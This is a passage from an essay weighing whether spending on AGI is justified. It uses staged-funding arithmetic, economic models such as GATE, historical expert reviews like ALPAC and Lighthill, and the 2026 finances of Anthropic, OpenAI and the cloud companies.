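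1. The chance of a pass is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235.
2. After a pass, the chance that the goal is reachable rises from 5% to 0.045 / 0.235 = 19%.
3. The average result is 0.045 × 1,000 − 0.235 × 95 − 5 = 17.7.

So the funder gains about 18 on average, although it starts with no more evidence than before. With the trial, the project breaks even if the goal is at least 2.9% likely to be reachable, compared with 10% without it.

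But a trial is useful only if unreachable goals often fail it. If an unreachable goal passes 90% of the time, just as a reachable one does, a pass leaves the chance that the goal is reachable at 5%. Continuing would then cost the remaining 95 for an expected benefit of 50. The funder should stop whatever the result, so the trial is a waste of money and the project isn't worth starting. With the other numbers unchanged, the trial is worth paying for only if an unreachable goal passes less than about 40% of the time.

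The funder must also be able to keep its money. Suppose it has signed contracts under which it owes 76 of the remaining 95 whatever the trial shows. Stopping after a failure then saves only 19, and the average result is

0.045 × 1,000 − 0.235 × 95 − 0.765 × 76 − 5 = −40.5

The trial is just as informative as before, but the funder can no longer do much with the information. Once it has promised more than about 23 of the 95, it would do better not to start. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, cites a similar warning from management research that paying in steps helps only if the possible loss is limited and there is a real decision to make later.

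The fifth premise is therefore wrong about small steps. A funder needs very little evidence before paying for a small step if its tests can give a negative result and the funder can then withhold the rest of the money. OpenAI's first years came close to this arrangement, since its founders planned to spend only a small part of the money donors had pledged at first. The premise gets stronger as the steps get larger and the companies sign contracts they can't cancel.

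The companies' choice of tests also matters. Chinchilla was a good test of a scaling law because it could have performed worse than Gopher. A higher score on a popular benchmark is much weaker evidence about AGI, because the next model would probably beat the last one whether the method leads to AGI or levels off well short of it. A better test would be a task that sceptics expect language models to keep failing, such as designing a useful new test of AI, which the models in METR's November update could not do.

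### The argument from the size of the prize

Some defenders of the spending argue that AGI would be so valuable that doubts about it hardly matter. Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, has built a detailed economic model that supports this argument. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a simulation of the world economy that runs in a loop:

1. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
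2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks that people now do.
3. AI workers increase the world's output.
4. Some of the extra output goes back into AI.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time. By default, according to the model's documentation, the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. AI reaches that point once training reaches 10^36.5 effective operations, about 60 billion times as many as in the largest training run at the start of the simulation. The figure comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which based its estimates on the human brain and evolution. Epoch calls the figure highly uncertain and allows values from 10^33 to 10^41.

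Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that an economic model put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at 25 trillion dollars, or 24% of world output. The Stargate project, at 500 billion dollars, is 2% of that amount. They explain that the world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year and that full automation would capture much of this, so it could be worth paying a huge sum to make it happen sooner.

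They then made the planner less confident, with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. They also assumed that AI developers would capture only part of the benefit of their research. The best level of investment fell to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI.

GATE assumes that AGI is reachable, so it can't be evidence that it is. Even when the planner in the model has doubts, the technical paper still assumes that the true path ends in full automation. This is reasonable in a model of what AGI would do to the economy, but it means the result is only that investing much more pays if enough compute can automate every task.

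The planner's doubts are also mild, because even the pessimistic outcome would be very valuable. In that case AI still does 30% of all tasks, and Potlogea and Ho found that the economy might then grow by more than 20% a year on the default settings. Many critics worry instead that the money will buy better chatbots and coding tools but nothing close to AGI.

Early progress in the model is also uninformative, like a trial that everything passes. The possible paths are identical until one of them levels off, so in Potlogea and Ho's example the planner learns nothing about full automation until AI has automated more than 30% of tasks. In an example from the documentation, the planner initially gives full automation a 20% chance and raises it to 45% when AI has automated more than half of all tasks. (The formula in the technical paper would give 40%.) If real AI progress is like this, investors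 would learn very little from years of steady gains about whether AI can automate the last tasks.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that announced the model, calls some of the model's predictions unrealistic and advises readers to use it only for general patterns. The model assumes that software can replace people at every task without robots, ignores shortages of training data, and leaves out competition between companies. Other omissions, such as AI's effect on research in other fields, make its predictions too conservative. Potlogea and Ho think the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, and they cannot fully explain why real investment is so far below the model's recommended level. They take the gap as some evidence that investors are too timid, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt the model.

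### Huge prizes and tiny probabilities

Anyone who multiplies a prize by its probability can justify almost any project by making the prize large enough. If the goal in the earlier example were worth 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, paying 100 at once would look like a bargain even with a one in 5,000 chance of success:

0.0002 × 1,000,000 − 100 = 100

The philosopher Nick Bostrom mocked this reasoning in 2009 with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger instead asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to bring back far more money tomorrow. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can raise the promised amount until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In practice nobody can tell a chance of one in 5,000 from one in 5 million, so this reasoning favours whoever describes the biggest prize. The AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint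 about AGI.

A defender can answer that the chance of AGI is not tiny, since very few researchers in the Cybernews survey thought that nobody could build it. That is a good answer to anyone who compares AGI to the mugger's promise, but it only addresses whether AGI is possible. An investor needs to know the chance that a particular company will get there by a particular method, and a government or charity should ask how much difference its money would make. If rivals would build AGI anyway, another $10 billion might only bring it forward by a few weeks or change who owns it. Altman took much the same view in his 2015 email to Musk.

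Another answer is that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot. GATE includes this by measuring the value of consumption *c* as

*u*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

η determines how quickly extra consumption loses value. If today's consumption is 1 and η is 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1/*c*. Doubling consumption is then worth 0.5, but unlimited consumption is worth only 1. Giving up a tenth of today's consumption means a loss of 0.11. In a single gamble with these stakes, the chance of winning would have to be more than 10%, however large the prize. The required chance would be lower if the sacrifice were short and the benefits lasted for many years, as defenders of AGI hope, but the promise of a bigger prize wouldn't by itself shrink it towards zero.

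### Other uses of the money

Even a project with a good average result may not be worth funding if the same money would achieve more elsewhere. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce recommends putting effort into the most rewarding line of inquiry until it is no more rewarding than the next best, then into both until neither is better than a third, and so on. By this rule, the first billion dollars spent on AGI research could be justified but not the hundredth billion, if other research would by then be more rewarding.

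Peirce also points out that if one kind of knowledge can replace another, having the first makes the second less valuable. Supporters present AGI as a replacement for much other research. Someone who accepts that AGI is coming soon therefore has a reason to put off that research, which is roughly how Eric Schmidt reasoned about climate change. But people who pursue AGI without assuming it will arrive soon should keep the other research going in case the attempt fails.

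AGI research may also draw money away from other approaches to AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's researchers expect that continued progress with current methods will reduce the incentive to invest in alternatives. They also see little evidence of any mature alternative with similar promise. They may be right, but alternatives are likely to stay immature if nobody funds them.

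How much other research suffers depends on where the resources would otherwise have gone. A pension fund that hadn't bought shares in an AI company would probably have bought other shares, which wouldn't have helped malaria research. But a university or hospital could often use the researchers, chips and electricity now.

Governments have more freedom to choose among projects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises them not to wait for experts to agree, and to prioritize investments that are useful whether or not AGI arrives, such as training technical staff and building better ways to evaluate AI. This advice is sensible for taxpayers' money but less helpful to venture capitalists, who hope to profit from bets that other people think are foolish.

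### Harm to other people

The economist Ben Golub points out in a review published by Epoch AI that GATE adds up everyone's consumption but leaves out the harm that AI might do. He lists benefits that companies don't capture, such as knowledge that spreads to other firms, but also dangers they don't have to pay for, including political instability and loss of control over weapons and biological hazards. He concludes that it is "not obvious" that society spends too little on AI research, and that slowing it down may be good for society. Potlogea and Ho agree that readers should weigh such harms against their conclusion.

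In the worked example, with the good trial and no long contracts, the project succeeds 4.5% of the time and the funder gains 17.7 on average. If success would also do 390 worth of harm to other people, the average harm would cancel that gain, even though the prize is worth 1,000. The funder would still go ahead, because it doesn't bear the harm.

Better evidence that the goal is reachable raises the expected harm along with the expected benefit, so it doesn't solve this problem. If success would do more than about 930 worth of harm, a higher chance of success makes the project worse for society as a whole. Staged funding also gives outsiders only limited protection. A company can stop paying after a failed trial, but it can't always take back a model it has released or a method its rivals have copied. People who might be harmed therefore need evidence about safety, which a test of whether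 AGI is reachable would not provide.

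## Earlier programmes whose goals were put to the test

Governments have several times asked independent experts whether a technology they were funding or considering was likely to work. Some of these reviews ended research programmes, and one helped to start the project that built the atomic bomb. The cases here were chosen because they are famous, so they show how such reviews can go right or wrong but not how often.

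### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s the US government began funding research on machine translation, mainly so that Americans could read Soviet science. The researchers wanted a program that would turn Russian technical text into English as good as an American scientist would write. In October 1963 the National Science Foundation, on behalf of itself, the Defense Department and the CIA, asked for outside advice. The National Academy of Sciences responded by appointing the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

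ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put federal spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) suggests that $12–13 million is closer, because the $20 million included conferences, computer equipment and the committee's own costs.

ALPAC accepted two reasons for funding such work: that it was challenging science relevant to the agency's mission, or that it clearly promised early savings or better results. It decided that the agencies had mostly paid for the second reason, so it examined whether the machines were useful:

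- People who read raw machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.
- The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to correct, cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Outside contractors charged $33 for translating the same amount by hand.
- The Air Force's system took 109 days on average to deliver a document. Contractors usually took 65 days, plus 1.3 days for each 1,000 words.
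- The government had no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month.

ALPAC also printed samples from four systems that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The results were harder to read than those from a demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM ten years earlier, and ALPAC called such early successes "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the 1954 program only had to handle a small set of sentences, whereas the later systems worked on unprepared text. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that translation programs had got worse, but it does show how little funders could learn from the demonstration about translating ordinary text.

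The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", but it did not say that the goal was out of reach. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said nobody knew when researchers would have the necessary knowledge. ALPAC wanted the government to keep funding language research, but as science, and Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year. In Laudan's terms, the committee thought the idea was worth pursuing but did not accept that it would soon work.

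It also recommended practical aids for human translators. At a German military agency, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text, and translators working without one took 66% more time on average.

The agencies acted mainly on the negative part of the report. Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had machine-translation projects, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. According to Hutchins, substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, though he adds that several projects had ended before the report and a few survived into the 1970s.

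ALPAC was right about the near future. Free translation programs that millions of people use every day arrived only in the 2000s, and they became much better when Google and others switched to neural networks around 2016. ALPAC was less right about how researchers would improve machine translation. Around 1990 a group at IBM made progress with very little linguistics, by having a computer work out which words tended to correspond in the English and French records of Canada's parliament. The method needed computing power and digital text that nobody had in 1966.

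The committee also underestimated demand because it considered only American officials' and scientists' need for translations from Russian. Hutchins faults it for ignoring commerce and industry. Once translation cost almost nothing, people found uses for it, such as reading hotel reviews, that no one could have identified by counting paid translators.

### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

While ALPAC was at work, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, asked for an assessment of its AI programme. It recruited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there (Brey, 2001). According to the encyclopaedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer, who hired him, expected an impartial critic and held back the scathing paper he received. Armer eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to withhold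 it.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, began with the 1957 predictions of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Dreyfus reported that the chess program written by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Another researcher had praised a program for finding a geometrical proof that great mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

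Dreyfus thought he saw a pattern of quick success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first person to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus thought AI was in this position because people don't seem to reason by going through explicit facts. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally the race depends on something else, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ignored most of them would sometimes miss a fact that mattered. Dreyfus thought that people keep such facts at the edge of their attention and notice them when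 they become relevant.

He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but said that in practice nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. So he advised against any direct attempt to build intelligent machines for the time being. He recommended that researchers combine computers with people, study the human abilities that programs lacked, and in the long run develop machines that were not digital.

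The people Dreyfus had criticised were furious. Seymour Papert of MIT mocked him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* for reviving an "old game" of curious arguments about AI. In 1967 an MIT program beat Dreyfus at chess, which was embarrassing because he had written that no program could play even amateur chess.

Simon's deadline passed that same year without a computer champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years late, mostly by searching through moves much faster than earlier programs could. Chess researchers thus reached their goal by improving an existing method, while translation researchers had to find a new one. Dreyfus's comparison is a good warning against calling every improvement progress, but it doesn't help anyone predict whether improving a method will be enough.

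Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, checked the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation and judged that neural networks now outperform people in three: games, translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, but the mathematical results of 2026 seem to weaken it. All these networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of the machine, though he was closer to right about the method. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two schools of AI, one based on logic and problem solving and the other on learning and simulated neurons. The 1965 criticism applies mainly to the first, and the second produced today's language models.

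### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. It supported the field through grants to several universities rather than a single big programme. Quarrels within the large department at Edinburgh had added to the council's worries. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion.

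Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave it after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He divided the field into three categories:

- A was advanced automation, such as machines that read handwriting.
- C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system.
- B was "building robots", which he saw as a bridge between the other two. It included programs that played games, stacked blocks or solved common-sense problems.

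He thought A and C had clear aims and some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He doubted that there were good reasons for B, the category closest to what people now call AGI. The council published his report in 1973.

Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each step of a problem. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, sequences. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need 26 days. Looking one move further for each side would take 87 years. He inferred that general methods would work only on toy problems, and that harder ones would need detailed knowledge supplied by people.

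In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the start, and pointed out that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. One such device, already in use, lets a program stop examining a move once it finds a good reply to that move. In the best case, this cuts the 2.3 trillion sequences to about 3 million. The explosion is therefore a serious obstacle to blind search, but it doesn't rule out methods that search selectively. Guerzhoy made a similar point about the Ingenia theorem half a century later.

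McCarthy also objected that Lighthill's categories had no place for AI's own goal, which was to study how problems can be solved regardless of whether a brain or a machine solves them. But he admitted that much AI research had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody made a computer do something new and published the fact without explaining how or why it worked. He also conceded that inventors of supposedly general methods had made predictions with specific dates and been wrong.

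He bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, and lost when the Scottish master David Levy won a match against the leading program that year. Yet he also wrote that he did not see how to set a date after which the field should count as a disappointment if programs had not reached master-level chess. He was willing to bet his own money on a date but not to have the field judged by one, and critics now say much the same about the laboratories.

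After the report, the British government stopped supporting AI at most universities. Lighthill was right that results had fallen well short of promises, and McCarthy himself called the research "only moderately successful". Lighthill's forecast was less accurate. According to the encyclopaedia article *Lighthill report*, he expected that within 25 years category A would become ordinary engineering, C would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon B. Researchers were still working on B when that period ended in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

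The cuts also affected approaches that the report hardly criticised. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, whose comments appear in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), was supervising Geoffrey Hinton, a doctoral student at Edinburgh who wanted to work on neural networks. Hinton later had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States, where he helped to develop the training method that language models still use. A more favourable report might not have brought those models any sooner, because the computers of the 1970s were far too slow for them.

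### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year plan to build computers that reasoned by logic and could converse with their users. The ministry spent over 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. Unlike the American and British agencies, it set measurable targets at the start. One was a machine that made between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when existing machines managed at most about 100,000. Another was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would get 90% of the work right and leave the rest to people.

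The ministry divided the project into three phases and reviewed it between them, which resembles staged funding. But no outside committee decided whether the project should continue, and the ministry used its reviews to narrow the aims rather than to end the work. The plans for conversation and translation shrank over the years.

By 1992 the researchers had built parallel computers with hundreds of processors. By their own account, these passed 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. They had also written an operating system for the machines and a program that proved some new theorems in algebra. But the machines could not hold a conversation with a person. Ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that companies had little reason to buy special machines for logic. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

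The project came close to meeting its computer engineering targets but failed to meet its AI targets. Its planners had assumed that a machine making enough inferences per second would behave intelligently. The speed target was easy to measure, but reaching it showed only that the machines were fast. Similarly, reaching the loss predicted by a scaling law could fail to show that a model is intelligent. Machines later learned to converse and translate, but through methods that owe almost nothing to the project's programming language.

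Foreign governments reacted before the results of Japan's programme were known. In 1983 Britain launched the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million, largely for fear of falling behind Japan. This put public money back into AI ten years after the Lighthill report. Alvey's planners were responding to a Japanese promise, much as van Lente described, when nobody yet had good evidence that the Japanese plan would work.

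### The MAUD report on the atomic bomb

At the start of the Second World War, most physicists who had thought about an atomic bomb believed it would need tons of uranium, too much for an aircraft to carry. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about a pound of the rare form uranium-235 might be enough. An atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to sustain itself. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so above a certain size, called the critical mass, the reaction accelerates.

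The British government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD and led by George Thomson, to find out whether this was right. University teams measured how uranium responds to fast neutrons and designed a way to separate uranium-235 by pumping a gas through fine membranes. All this cost very little compared with building a factory. In July 1941 the committee reported that it had begun with "more scepticism than belief", but that a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. It gave figures that anyone can now check:

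| | MAUD estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 11 kg | 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Explosive force | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons |
| Separation plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | About $500 million for the gas plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee |
| First bomb | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 |

The committee's review was excellent, but it was right on only two of the four senses of "reachable". It correctly judged that a bomb was possible and that somebody could make one by a known method. It badly misjudged the cost, and its date was off by about a year and a half.

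The British sent the report to Washington, where officials had been undecided about uranium. It helped persuade President Roosevelt to back a full effort in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion. If the committee had known the true cost, it might have told Britain not to try, but the United States could afford the higher cost.

### The 2006 review of molecular manufacturing

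The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s that tiny machines could build almost any product by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. He argued that such machines were possible because living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins, which resembles the existence argument for AGI. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and neither man persuaded the other.

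The US government was by then spending over $1 billion a year on nanotechnology, though hardly any of it on Drexler's idea. In a 2003 law Congress asked for a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was technically feasible, and the National Research Council answered in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*. The report examined Drexler's calculations and found that theory alone could not settle the question. Nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would run, how many errors they would make, how complex their products could be or which line of research would lead to them. The report advised the government to fund researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

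Little money followed. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty a grant to test some of the proposed reactions, and his group flipped pairs of atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. Twenty years after the review, nobody has built a molecular factory, but so few people have tried that this is only weak evidence against the idea. The committee still seems right to have refused to make a prediction, but its refusal left supporters without a target that would oblige anyone to fund the next step if they met it.

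### Judging the method and judging the goal

ALPAC examined a method and was careful not to rule out the goal. Dreyfus also had good evidence against a method, but went on to conclude that no digital computer could reach the goal. Lighthill went furthest, treating the failures of existing programs as a reason to doubt that the goal made sense at all, and his long-run forecast was the worst of the three. Some readers of the AAAI survey also drew conclusions about the goal from evidence about a method.

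| Who judged | What they judged | Near-term advice | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPAC | A method's cost and quality | Sound | Machines translate well, by other methods |
| Dreyfus | Programs that follow explicit rules | Mostly sound | Wrong about digital computers |
| Lighthill | A whole field | Too sweeping | Researchers kept pursuing the goal |
| MAUD committee | Goal, method, cost and date | Sound | Right about the bomb, far too low on cost |
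| National Research Council | The evidence for a goal | Sound, though few people acted on it | Still open |

A reviewer who underestimates a technology's long-run prospects can still be right that it is a poor investment, because returns that arrive decades later are worth much less. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would have needed about $11.50 back in 2016 for every dollar spent on machine translation in 1966 to break even. Most of the early work would have failed that test, even though machines now translate well. But when funders cut off a whole field, as in Britain, they also lose the cheap research that might lead to a better method. ALPAC's advice to stop buying the product but keep funding the science was better, and the agencies would have done well to follow both parts.

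Such a review of AGI research would be harder to carry out today, and its findings would be harder to enforce. Three agencies paid for most American machine translation research, so one committee could effectively end it. The money for AGI comes from many competing investors, none of whom has to accept a committee's findings. They may still withdraw for their own reasons, as investors did after the railway and telecom bubbles.

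The laboratories also sell products they develop while pursuing AGI. ALPAC's most damaging evidence was that the Air Force paid more for machine translation than for human translation, which was better. A similar comparison now would often favour the machine, especially in translation, whether or not anyone can build AGI. Sales of chatbots and coding tools could therefore keep funding the research long after a committee had found good evidence that AGI can't be reached.

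The MAUD committee also had a theory to work with. Its physicists could measure a few properties of uranium in a university laboratory and use them to calculate whether a bomb would explode. Scaling laws give AI researchers no threshold for AGI comparable to critical mass. Until someone finds one, even a very good committee would probably have to answer as the National Research Council did in 2006.

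## Whether the investment is speculative, and what the companies answer

In May 2019, two months after OpenAI set up a company in which investors could earn a profit, Sam Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos that OpenAI had no revenue and no plan for getting any. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman replied that he really believed it.

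An investor who thought AGI was out of reach had little reason to put money into OpenAI that year. The complaint's first premise, that the prospect of AGI justifies the spending, was therefore close to literally true at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since gained hundreds of millions of users and tens of billions of dollars in revenue. How speculative the investment is now depends largely on whether sales of chatbots and coding tools could repay it without AGI.

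### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later. A prospectus is better evidence than an interview because investors can sue an American company over false statements in it, though Anthropic still chose what to stress. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) and Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

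| | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Spending on compute | 7.3 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Operating loss | 8.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Net loss | 42.0 | 80.7 | 23.3 |

Most of the $80.7 billion loss is a $72.4 billion accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans to Anthropic that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, those shares are worth more, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody. Most of the remaining $8.4 billion also arose outside the company's operations. The operating loss, which compares sales with the cost of running the business, is a much better guide to how Anthropic is doing.

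Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It returned to a loss in the third, partly because it ran short and had to buy $5 billion of compute at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long contracts. thezvi notes that by the end of June the company had used up only about $9 billion of the money it had raised.

Selling Claude is profitable before research costs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of the year on running Claude for paying customers, so it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After marketing and cloud companies' cut for reselling Claude, it kept 66 cents. Research uses up the rest, and at least two-thirds of the compute bill went to training, experiments and Anthropic's own use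 of Claude.

Most of the compute goes into future models rather than the ones on sale, which gives the first premise some support. But building a better coding tool and making progress towards AGI require many of the same experiments, so the accounts can't show which of the two Anthropic is paying for.

### Anthropic's computing commitments

A company that wants a data centre in 2028 has to order it well in advance, so Anthropic has signed contracts for far more compute than it uses today. Published totals for these contracts differ widely. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports the lowest, which Reuters took from a draft of the prospectus in September. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) gives a count by Fortune. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports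 that Anthropic published its own total in November.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, in CNA | Deals with six partners in the draft prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | Fortune, in UA.News | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in the October prospectus, adding minimums, maximums and estimates together |
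| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in The Standard | Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, some running to 2045 |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that even the largest total leaves out Anthropic's planned spending of $125–150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion on AMD's, because those deals have no fixed price. Including them brings the total above $1 trillion.

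Anthropic has to pay about 80% of the $518 billion. It owes Google $111.1 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31.4 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, and another $161.2 billion in rent for equipment from Broadcom. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon, it has to pay the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. By October, Microsoft's minimum had risen and Anthropic had signed another large deal, with the cloud company Nscale. Together these five contracts come to about $475 billion, which Anthropic can avoid paying only if a supplier breaks the contract or fails to deliver.

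Anthropic's largest contract with an early termination option is with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027, although Michael Hiltzik's Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) lists it among the contracts Anthropic can't cancel. The 80% applies only to the September total, so it can't be used to calculate a share of the $895.4 billion.

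Staged funding works only if the funder can stop, and Anthropic has given up much of its freedom to do so. It owes $69.8 billion for the 12 months to September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from leaks and people who have seen its presentations to investors. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* describes accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. The Information reported the 2026 results, which appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

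| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.7 | 8.8 |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

OpenAI's position is much weaker than Anthropic's. In 2025 it spent $7.5 billion on running its products and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which together slightly exceeded its revenue. It would have lost money that year even if it had done no research. In late 2026, about 8.5% of ChatGPT users had a paid plan.

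OpenAI's forecasts have also changed a great deal in a year. In December 2025, The Economist's *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* reported that the company expected to burn $17 billion of cash in 2026. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its revenue forecast has risen too. Figures in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) imply that OpenAI once expected about $100 billion in 2028. It now expects $105 billion in 2027.

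### The cloud companies

Larger companies build most of the data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2025. After reporting their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, by the Financial Times' count. Until recently they funded nearly all of this spending from profits on advertising, software and shopping, which made the boom safer than one funded by loans.

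Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after running the business and paying for new assets, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, spent more cash than it took in and borrowed to cover the gap.

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear as debt on the cloud companies' books. In October 2025 Meta moved its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana into a joint venture, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the venture. It raised about $27 billion, mostly from lenders. Meta rents the site and can leave after four years, but it has promised to cover part of the loss if it leaves and the site is worth too little.

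### Could present products repay the money?

Suppliers and shareholders need very different amounts. Anthropic's suppliers only need it to pay its bills, and a rough calculation shows what that would take:

1. The commitments that fall between October 2027 and December 2030 come to 447.5 − 69.8 = $377.7 billion, or about $116 billion a year.
2. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing took about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving 81 cents for compute and everything else.
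3. To pay for the compute, Anthropic would therefore need revenue of 116 / 0.81 = $143 billion a year, plus enough for salaries.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. It would have to roughly double, which would take two more quarters of 47% growth like the last one and wouldn't require AGI.

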